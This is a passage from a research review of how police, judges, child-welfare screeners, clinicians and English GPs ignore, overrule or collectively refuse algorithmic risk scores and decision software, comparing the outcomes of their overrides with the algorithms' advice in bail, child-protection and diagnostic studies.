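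*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compares a police department with a criminal court. People in both resented the tools because they feared that software would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. They responded with foot-dragging and with what the paper calls data obfuscation, manipulating a system's data so that it becomes useless. The main difference was that police officers were under direct pressure to use the tools, whereas the legal professionals could ignore them without consequences. Pruss found no such surveillance by managers in Pennsylvania, which may be why the judges there forgot about their tool instead of working against it.

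Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to places where it is harder to see. Pruss found some support for this among probation officers, who have great freedom in writing their reports. In one county, the reports recommend a specific sentence. A judge there who ignores the algorithm may still rely on the probation officer's judgment, which the public never sees.

Both Los Angeles programs ended, but probably not mainly because of the officers' resistance. Activists in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had pushed the city's inspector general to audit the department's technology. Purves, Davis and Gilbert report in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that the auditors found officers had not consistently recorded the time they spent in PredPol areas, which nobody had noticed in nearly ten years. The department dropped Operation LASER in 2019 after an audit found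 that officers applied it very unevenly. It ended its PredPol contract in April 2020, citing the financial strain of the pandemic.

Officers' incomplete records may have left PredPol without evidence in its favour when money ran short. But nobody has shown that the gaps were deliberate, and the same gaps would have made it harder for outsiders to check where the software was sending police. The department also kept the general approach, listing "enhancing data-driven policing" as its first activity for reducing crime in its strategic plan for 2019 to 2021.

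An individual refusal may achieve little. One captain called predicting which people would commit crimes "a civil liberties nightmare" and told Brayne he would never allow it in his division. The division adopted it after he left.

### Child welfare teams

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, also disregarded most scores, but without any hostility to the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided which of 207 reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly assigned subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score below 9 meant a risk under 5%, and a score of 20 meant a risk of 35%.

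The teams were supposed to discuss the case first and look at the score afterwards. If the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. If it was in the middle, they ignored it. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what ..." The screen also showed the percentage risk for each score, which would have helped, but nobody in the transcripts discussed it.

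When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. They were right that the score could not include the new report. But some also assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, when the model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved towards looking into the case further.

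Across the reports, the scores had no statistically significant relationship with the decisions, but the sample was small. The published margin of error is wide enough that the odds of an investigation could still be roughly three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the regression that scores rarely changed minds.

Eiermann and colleagues found no overt resistance and no sign that caseworkers saw the tool as a threat to their authority. They suggest that the tool may have been too new, or that caseworkers, who tend not to stay long in the job, are in a weaker position than judges. The procedure may also have helped, because people who make up their minds before they see a score have little reason to feel threatened by it. Green proposed this order, with a preliminary decision before the algorithm's suggestion, as a way to improve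 oversight. In Douglas County it left the score with almost no influence, which is an improvement only if the first decision was usually right.

### Clinicians

A tool at Duke University Hospital failed within three weeks of its launch. The managers of the intensive care unit wanted fewer unnecessary admissions, so developers spent a year building software for emergency department clinicians to identify patients with a type of heart attack that did not require intensive care. The clinicians objected, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review based on five years of observing 15 such tools at Duke. One doctor said, "we don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job." The clinicians also had to enter data in a separate system, while the benefits went to another department, and senior managers and intensive care staff could see whether they had followed the recommendation.

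Developers handled some later tools differently. The developers of a tool to identify patients with low-risk blood clots in the lungs first asked emergency clinicians what problem they faced. The clinicians had trouble arranging the follow-up appointments that would let these patients safely go home, so the developers worked on that too. When clinicians pushed back against a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, its developers left the final diagnosis and the ordering of tests and drugs to the clinicians. The hospital created a clinical position to screen alerts from a kidney disease tool before they reached busy family doctors.

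The sepsis tool is the clearest example in this fieldwork of clinicians' objections changing the terms of deployment. But the article is advice to managers on getting staff to accept AI. Not all the changes gave clinicians more freedom. To encourage use of the blood clot tool, the hospital began measuring how well emergency clinicians identified and handled low-risk cases, even though clinicians had objected to the heart attack tool partly because it let others monitor their decisions.

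Duke had another tool, which predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge, and its use declined without any protest. *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes workshops in which clinicians, case managers and other staff tried to work out why use had risen and then fallen. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, fines hospitals with too many readmissions, which had led to training and early use. As readmissions became a less pressing problem, managers lost interest and training declined, and then the pandemic took everyone's attention. Staff also could not easily see that the tool worked, because readmissions are fairly rare and happen later.

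The researchers turned these accounts into a mathematical model that can simulate, for example, the effect of more training, but a simulation built from participants' explanations cannot confirm them. A better test would be to show some wards regular figures on the readmissions they had prevented and see whether they went back to using the tool. Still, this case is a warning against assuming that every unused tool has been refused, because tools that go unused for other reasons could have the same usage figures as boycotted ones.

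### What people say and what they do

Fieldwork is a good way to uncover workarounds that wouldn't show up in the software's records. The address that the Los Angeles officer typed by hand would have looked like any other location in the department's data. Fieldwork also shows how much practice varies inside one organization. In *Bonus Episode 7*, an interview about her book, Brayne says that officers in the same department did different things with data.

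People's accounts of their own decisions in interviews are less reliable. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 child welfare practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools. Nine said they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool, and very few simply deferred to it. Yet in the Douglas County recordings, scores changed only two decisions. Some of this gap may reflect the different tools and places. At two of Snow's four sites, people were also not yet using the tool in their daily work, so they were partly guessing. But practitioners may also have overstated their openness to advice, since it is easy to claim.

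Snow partly avoided this problem by giving practitioners invented cases. In one, the tool rated a boy as low-risk, but the practitioner had wrongly dismissed an almost identical case the week before. Several said they would be more cautious this time, and some admitted worry was influencing them. Recordings have their own weakness, since the Colorado caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

None of these methods can establish whether a child, patient or defendant was better off because someone ignored a score. That requires comparing outcomes, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) does in a field experiment on child protection with a sample of 4,681. The experiment randomized the families for which screening teams could consult a risk score. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions, although doing so was voluntary.

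## Measurements of decisions made against an algorithm's advice

A professional who ignores or overrules an algorithm can help or harm a defendant, child or patient, depending on how the professional's judgment compares with the algorithm's advice. Researchers have compared the two in bail hearings, child-protection screening and medical diagnosis, and the results vary widely.

Studies can compare professionals who have a tool with professionals who don't, which shows the effect of refusing it, or with the tool alone, which shows whether the right to overrule it improves decisions. Both comparisons matter, but many studies make only one. If a hospital found that its doctors diagnosed better with a tool than without it, but worse than the tool alone, then both refusing the tool and overruling it would harm patients.

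### Outcomes that nobody sees

A US judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Researchers call both pretrial misconduct, and they usually measure new crime by arrests, because nobody observes every crime. Court records show whether the judge was right about released defendants, but not about detained ones, who had no chance to miss court. This selective observation makes it hard to compare a judge with an algorithm, because the algorithm would have released some of the people the judge detained.

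Suppose, to take an invented case, that a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 defendants, 12 of whom commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. An algorithm ranks the same 100 people by risk, and a researcher asks what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. The two choices partly overlap:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
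| Judge and algorithm | 70 | 8 |
| Judge only | 10 | 4 |
| Algorithm only | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The algorithm's rate depends on the ten people whom only the algorithm would have released, and the court's records don't show how many of them would have committed misconduct. If two would have, the algorithm's total is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, and the judge's overrides made things worse. If six would have, its total is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%, and the overrides made things better.

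The researcher holds the number of releases at 80 because a judge who released only the 50 defendants who looked safest would usually have a lower misconduct rate, even if she were no better at judging risk. A judge may also overrule an algorithm because she wants to release more people, or fewer. Comparing them at equal release rates removes the effect of that preference, and the remaining difference reflects how well the judge and the algorithm each rank defendants by risk.

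Researchers can estimate the missing number from other judges' decisions. Some courts assign cases by shift, so which judge a defendant gets is nearly random. A lenient colleague might hear 100 similar cases and release all 80 defendants with low scores. If ten of those 80 commit misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 12.5%, and about two of the first judge's ten would have committed misconduct.

Few judges release every defendant, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) estimates the misconduct rate such a judge would have seen. Among defendants below a given risk score, it compares the share each judge released with the share of those released who committed misconduct. It fits a straight line through the judges' results, extends the line to a judge who releases everyone, and repeats this for each cutoff score. A simpler method would be to calculate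 the results twice, assuming first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have. In the paper's data, that method shows only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Bail judges in one large city

Angelova and colleagues applied their method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each judge saw a report with risk scores and a recommendation. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

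On average, these overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates, or about 300 more offences a year. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better even by choosing at random whom to release. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that the people they jailed were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. This finding is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% comes from extending the fitted line and could easily be off by a point or two, which might erase the gap, and the 70% has a margin of error of almost 30 points either way. The 2.4-point difference from the algorithm has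 a margin of error of less than one point.

The judges who outperformed the algorithm were similar to the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar-looking defendants.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To check this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts on file. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so whatever else they picked up about the defendant was useful, while the other judges did worse than their imitation, so their additional impressions were mostly noise.

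Some of that noise came from judges reacting to unrelated cases. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how judges behaved after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The weaker judges then released fewer unrelated defendants, and their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. In a survey, the weaker judges appeared to put more weight on demographic factors, including race, while the better ones considered factors such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

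All these judges had the scores and responded to them, so the study does not show how they would have done without a tool. But it undermines the idea that a profession's judgment deserves protection because some of its members are excellent. A general right to overrule this algorithm protected about nine judges whose overrides hurt for every one whose overrides helped. A court could in principle give more latitude to judges with a good record of overrides, but it would first have to measure that record, and judicial independence would make it hard to limit the other judges.

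### Kentucky and Virginia

In June 2011, a Kentucky law took effect that recommended against money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had access to each defendant's risk level, which was low, moderate or high. In the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

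The law added a recommendation without changing the predictions, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could measure the recommendation's separate effect. Moderate risk ended at a score of 13 and high risk began at 14. After the law, going from a score of 14 to 13 raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the increase was already 6.5 points, because the label was different and fewer defendants at 13 had a prior felony conviction. The difference between the two increases, 6.2 points, is the effect of the recommendation.

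That estimate may be slightly too high, because some judges had not consulted the risk levels until the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had used them in about 80% of cases, which puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so the effect is a 30% to 40% increase in the share of people near the cutoff who avoided it.

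Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less risky for the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever wrote the recommendation. This fits Esthappan's interviews, in which a judge admitted citing scores to justify releasing people. It also means that a judge who refuses a tool loses some political protection, and may detain defendants they would otherwise have released.

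But the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The actual increase looks small beside Albright's result partly because the two measure different things. Some defendants pay money bail and go home, so dropping the requirement for them does not change the release rate.

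The judges' freedom to disregard the recommendation also widened a racial gap. The new policy raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the difference in response arose because judges who heard more cases with Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Much less of it came from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently.

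Judges in Virginia used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that the scores changed how judges sentenced, but brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

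Virginia's judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they were pursuing aims other than preventing crime. Whether they wasted a useful tool depends on whether judges should consider those aims in sentencing.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on whether bail judges make worse decisions without looking at a risk score comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases there. In a random half of them, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature.

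The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably improve the decisions. On this evidence, a judge who refused to look at it would have done about as well. The tool alone did worse than the judge because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have gone on to commit a crime.

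Whether a judge's decisions are worse than a tool's, and by how much, depends on how bad each type of error is relative to the other. Suppose a judge and a tool each decide 100 invented cases. The judge orders 10 unnecessary cash bails and releases 15 people who are then arrested again. The tool orders 20 unnecessary bails and releases 10 people who are then arrested again. If the errors are equally bad, the judge does better, with 25 errors to the tool's 30. If a new arrest is three times as bad as an unnecessary bail, the tool does better, with a weighted total of 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 to the judge's 10 + 3 × 15 = 55.

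Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the full range of ratios between the weight given to an unnecessary bail and the weight given to a release that led to a new arrest. They found the judge clearly better than the tool at ratios of 1.78 or higher. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better.

This result is compatible with the mid-Atlantic study, where the algorithm outperformed nine judges in ten. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match how many people each judge released, which removed any difference in harshness. In Dane County the tool's own cutoff applied, and it was harsh. A judge can therefore rank defendants less accurately than a formula and still be right to reject its recommendations, if the cutoff between release and bail is in the wrong place.

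The Wisconsin results are also provisional. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and *Better Together?* notes that an earlier analysis of the trial evaluated only one judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had the language model Llama 3 decide the same cases, and it too was harsher than the judge. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models.

### Child protection

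In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a glitch caused the software used to screen child-protection reports to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. When the software had miscalculated a family's history, the workers could still look up the correct history in the county's data system.

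These overrides protected families from a faulty tool, which is what defenders of professional discretion hope for. But the workers corrected individual cases without discovering the glitch. The paper suggests they might have detected it if the county had given them more information. People who use a tool every day can evidently compensate for a fault without reporting it, so an agency that wants to learn from its staff has to look for patterns in their overrides.

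Allegheny's screeners also narrowed a racial gap in the tool's recommendations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this result after the county supplied corrected data. The smaller gap does not show that screeners picked the right children to investigate, or that families were treated more equally than before the county had a tool. A related study of the glitch, summarized on the website The Talking Machines, found no change in racial and economic disparities from before the tool to after.

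*Better Together?* measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on the child welfare agency's own decisions. When teams had access to a risk score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated the same share of reports. They investigated children with the highest scores no more often than before, so obeying the score does not explain the fall. The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to what it left out, such as who had custody and whether the family's situation had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, including those in which the notes recorded uncertainty.

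This is strong evidence against quietly not using that particular tool. The teams could and did disagree with the score, but children were safer only where the teams had it. A team that had stopped opening the tool would have lost that benefit.

The trial could not directly test whether the score would have done as well without the workers, because the law sometimes requires an investigation even when the predicted risk is low. *Better Together?* instead estimates a best case for the algorithm by assuming, among other things, that no child would have been worse off if workers had skipped an investigation that the algorithm would not have triggered. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score still did slightly better than this best case, though the difference could be due to chance.

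A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It randomized 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, they directed more foster placements and services to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no sign that racial gaps widened.

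The gains may not last. In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation let screening teams see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to study about 130,000 observations in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. The score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families but not of high-risk ones, and it mattered less over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool studied in *Better Together?*, so she had little reason to look for a weak result.

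Screeners' independent judgment may not last either. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline screeners made decisions closer to the scores than did senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. If new screeners never learn to decide without a score, an agency could lose the people who can overrule scores well, even if its staff are still formally allowed to do so.

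### Diagnosis

Trials of AI diagnosis can include an arm in which the AI decides alone, which would be unlawful or impractical in child protection. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomized trial, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic problems and tested a custom version of GPT built to work with them. The AI and the clinician each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed.

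| Who made the diagnosis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

A clinician who refused this tool would have been 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The gap between the AI alone and the clinicians who worked with it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that their corrections improved on it. Whether the AI's opinion came first or second made no significant difference, which is encouraging for Green's proposal that people decide first. Unlike the score in Douglas County, the AI's opinion still influenced decisions when it came second, perhaps because the synthesis showed clinicians each disagreement.

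Older trials gave a less favourable picture of working with AI. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% against 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a later trial of 92 physicians making decisions about managing patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models have improved so much since, including since the 2025 trial, that unaided doctors would probably fall further behind on the same cases today.

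Written cases favour the AI, however, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and typed up the answers, so the doctor and the software work from the same text. The screeners in *Better Together?* and the best bail judges seem to have helped because they had information the algorithm lacked. A doctor at the bedside may have the same advantage, at least until someone records what she has noticed. To test this, a hospital would have to compare diagnoses of real patients, including those who arrive with a vague story and no test results.

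### Mercy, consent and accountability

Many professionals would reject accuracy as the standard for these comparisons. A judge can show mercy in sentencing, a patient can decline the treatment most likely to work, and a person harmed by a decision may want someone to answer for it. If these professionals are right, a judge or doctor who predicts poorly may still be doing the job properly.

The strength of this defence depends on what the law allows the professional to consider. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so they cannot justify poor predictions of it by appealing to mercy. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several aims at once in sentencing. Pennsylvania's tool, for example, counted youth as a risk, while a judge may see it as a reason for leniency. Similarly, Haim and Vaithianathan note that the child-protection score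 in their county ignored the facts of the new report. The score therefore did not fully match the legal test for opening an investigation, and a screener who follows that test will sometimes have to depart from the score.

Legitimate values other than accuracy can justify only some departures from an algorithm's advice. A merciful judge should be lenient towards the same kinds of defendant from one week to the next, and Virginia's judges at least deviated in a consistent pattern. But mercy can't justify detaining more people because someone else's case went badly. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges who predicted poorly were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. They found instead that those judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the judges who predicted better narrowed it.

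Consent is a good reason to let a patient refuse software or a treatment it recommends. But a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnostic tool for all her patients takes the choice away from those who would have wanted the tool and leaves them worse informed, as with Pasquale's heart patient.

Accountability has had mixed effects in the bail studies. Because only lenient mistakes come to light, public scrutiny pushes judges towards detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. There are still good reasons to have a named person who must explain a decision and whose ruling a defendant can appeal, but a judge who has read the score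 can fill that role as well as one who hasn't.

Part of the dispute over values is about the cutoff, the risk score at which a tool recommends detention. Whoever sets it makes a moral judgment about how many unnecessary detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime. A professional who disagrees with that judgment can accept the prediction and still ask for a different cutoff, as the auditors in Pennsylvania did, or for the score without a recommendation.

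## Case histories of doctors' organized refusals

The evidence on what happens when a profession refuses a tool collectively comes from a few case histories, since the studies of bail, child protection and diagnosis compare individual decisions. Case histories can be good evidence of cause. When an employer gives way within days of a protest, the timing is strong evidence that the protest was the reason. But they are a poor guide to how often doctors win, because it is mainly the dramatic disputes that get written up.

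### Cedars-Sinai and computerized orders

In October 2002, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large private hospital in Los Angeles, introduced software called Patient Care Expert. Doctors had to type their orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them by hand. The software checked each order and warned about unusual requests, such as dangerous drug combinations or redundant lab tests. The hospital had built it in-house, and estimates of the cost went as high as $34 million. A California law required hospitals to carry out formal plans by 2005 to reduce medication errors.

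In January 2003, more than 400 physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center confronted administrators about the hospital's computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system at a tense Friday staff meeting, according to AP's *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003). They voted almost unanimously to urge the hospital to halt the system until it had fixed the problems. The hospital suspended it the following week, after three months of use.

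The doctors complained mostly about time and alerts. In the 2005 NBC News article *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, a lung specialist said that a task he used to finish in three minutes took 30 to 40 on the computer. One doctor who doubted such figures timed colleagues with a stopwatch to prove that they were exaggerating. An infectious disease specialist said the software rejected his order for an antibiotic because he had rounded the recommended dose of 928 milligrams up to one gram, as pharmacies dispense the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams. The hospital had consulted only a fraction of its 2,000 doctors about the design and had switched everyone over at once.

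This case has the clearest cause of any in which doctors stopped a tool. The hospital suspended the software within days of the vote, even though it had a legal reason to keep it and had spent millions on it. It could hardly have replaced 400 physicians, and those with private practices could presumably have taken their patients elsewhere. Hirschman thought this kind of exit made complaints effective.

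Suspending the software may have cut some protection for patients, though. During the three months, doctors withdrew 35% of the orders that triggered an alert, which the hospital's head of information services took as a sign that the software was preventing harm. The alerts also exposed a veteran physician who had been prescribing ten times the correct dose of a drug for 20 years, while nurses silently corrected him. After the suspension, the hospital relied on extra staff to double-check orders. The physician in charge of safety procedures admitted that technology could do this better.

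The 35% figure probably overstates the benefit, because a doctor who withdraws an order has not necessarily made a mistake. The specialist who wanted to give one gram of antibiotic would have had to withdraw a correct order. Such software can also cause errors. California Healthline's *Washington Post Examines Study on Problems With Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* describes research at a Philadelphia hospital that linked one such system to weekly problems, including wrong doses.

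Other hospitals made computerized ordering work. The head of information technology at a Boston hospital, who blogs as geekdoctor (2008), wrote that his hospital had used it since 2001, and he described Cedars-Sinai as an example of bad software implemented badly. He also cited a study of six Massachusetts community hospitals in which one patient in ten suffered a serious and avoidable medication mistake. The doctors at Cedars-Sinai therefore had good grounds for rejecting this software, but their patients stood to lose more the longer the hospital went without a replacement.

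In January 2004 the Cedars-Sinai board put computerized ordering on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*, and moved on to admissions, billing and orders from nursing units. A year later, the hospital was waiting for the technology to improve and perhaps for more young doctors who were used to computers. Only about 6% of US hospitals had such systems in 2005, so Cedars-Sinai wasn't unusually far behind.

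When alerts came back, their content was different. Healthcare Innovation's *At iHT2-Beverly Hills, Scott Weingarten, M.D. Explains How Cedars-Sinai MDs Successfully Adopted Evidence-Based Alerts* describes alerts that appear when a doctor departs from a Choosing Wisely recommendation. In that campaign, which began in 2012, medical specialty societies list tests and treatments that patients often don't need. The old software had questioned fairly basic decisions, but the new alerts relied on advice from doctors' own societies, which addressed one of the main complaints of 2003. Ordering software improved everywhere during that decade, however, so the revolt was only partly responsible for the better design.

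### Sedasys

Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, a machine Johnson & Johnson designed to sedate patients without an anesthesiologist. It gave patients propofol, a sedative that can suppress breathing, and monitored their vital signs. A nurse or doctor with no training in general anesthesia could run it. According to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016), it could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200.

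The American Society of Anesthesiologists took its objections to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2009, an outside panel advised the FDA to approve Johnson & Johnson's machine, even though the society had spoken against it. The society's concerns included a lack of safety data and limits in how the machine measured oxygen in the blood, according to Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, and the company appealed.

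In May 2013, the FDA approved Sedasys only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy patients during two routine procedures, colonoscopy and an examination of the upper digestive tract, according to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013). The society then formed a committee to study the restrictions and arranged for its leaders to meet the company about supervision, training and follow-up studies. It eventually dropped its campaign.

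The society may not deserve credit for these limits. Gizmodo reported that the company had originally considered the machine for several surgeries and agreed to restrict it. But AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* shows that the version the FDA turned down in 2010 was already meant for colonoscopy patients, so the restriction to routine procedures was not just a concession made to win approval in 2013. The society may have contributed to the three-year delay if its safety concerns influenced the FDA.

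Only four hospitals were using Sedasys by mid-2015, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. In a statement quoted in Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said only that it wanted to focus on high-growth investments. NCSES's *Case study*, a summary by the US government's statistics center for science and engineering, gives the root cause as "no market demand", but under that heading it lists the society's opposition and the small number of permitted procedures.

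Organized opposition is a weak explanation for the poor sales, because the society was already negotiating with the company in 2013, before the October 2014 launch date given by NCSES. Individual anesthesiologists could still have argued against buying the machine at their own hospitals, and a hospital that depends on them for major surgery would have had reason to listen. Price wasn't an obvious obstacle, since sedation with the machine was supposed to cost about a tenth as much as sedation by an anesthesiologist. But a hospital that bills insurers for an anesthesiologist's time could have lost revenue by switching.

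The company also began recalling the machine in May 2015, seven months after the launch, because disinfecting the control unit in ways the instructions did not specify had damaged its plastic. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists the recall as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. Separating these explanations would require the purchasing records of hospitals that considered the machine and turned it down. Without those records, the narrow approval and the recall seem at least as important as the campaign.

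Anesthesiologists kept their role in these procedures, but patients and insurers lost the chance of a much cheaper option. The company, which had a financial interest in promoting the machine, also said it reduced oversedation and helped patients recover faster. If that was true, patients lost medical benefits as well as savings.

### England's GPs and prescribing software

General practitioners (GPs) in England mostly run their own practices under a national contract with the National Health Service (NHS). Local NHS bodies called integrated care boards often install "medicines optimisation software" on GPs' computers, which suggests a cheaper drug when the GP is about to prescribe. In August 2024, during a dispute over the contract, the doctors' union, the British Medical Association, gave practices a list of actions to choose from, including switching this software off.

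As worded in *Actions to support General Practice* (2024), by the local GP committee Essex LMC, the instruction covered only software installed for saving money or rationing care "rather than the clinical benefit of your patients". A practice could therefore keep software that warned about dangerous drug combinations.

Practices could do this lawfully because much of the software was optional, but the NHS can change what is optional. The BMA's list also included GP Connect: Update Record, a function that lets others, such as pharmacists, add codes to a GP's patient records. It isn't an algorithmic tool, but it shows what can happen when a refusal depends on being able to switch software off. In July 2024, the BMA learned that NHS England, which runs the health service, was moving to stop practices from switching the function off. According to Pulse's *Practices take urgent collective action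 to switch off GP Connect update*, the BMA told GPs on a Friday to switch it off immediately, and practices across England did so over the weekend.

NHS England then changed the GP contract to require practices to turn the function on by 1 October 2025. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *RCGP and BMA urge government to put GP Connect rollout 'on hold'* reports that a joint committee of the union and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked for a postponement and set out three steps that would satisfy it. One was for NHS England to acknowledge that it was accountable for how the function worked. Switching the function off had delayed it by a little over a year at most, except in practices willing to break their contract.

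GP practices still had the prescribing software in 2026, when the BMA began another round of action over another imposed contract. Of about 17,000 members who voted, 99% had rejected the contract. Practices stopped signing voluntary data-sharing agreements on 1 May. From 1 June, the union asked them to remove non-contractual prescribing software or ignore it for new prescriptions. BMA's *GPs in England begin next phase of collective action* (2026) argues that the software recommends cheaper medicines even when they may not be in a patient's best interests. Where a local contract requires the software, BMA's *GP collective action* advises GPs to bypass its cost-saving recommendation and discuss giving up the contract. Clinicians elsewhere have quietly avoided using such tools on their own, and the union was in effect organizing the same behaviour.

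Neither round seems to have changed the NHS's terms for deploying the software, and the BMA's main demands were about other things. Its *GPs in England target unsafe and underfunded transfers of hospital work* lists two immediate grievances: a requirement to seek specialists' advice through a set procedure, and unlimited patient access to online consultations. The software was convenient to refuse because switching it off costs the NHS money without closing a surgery. If the BMA settled the contract dispute and told GPs to turn the prompts back on unchanged, that would be good evidence that it mainly wanted leverage.

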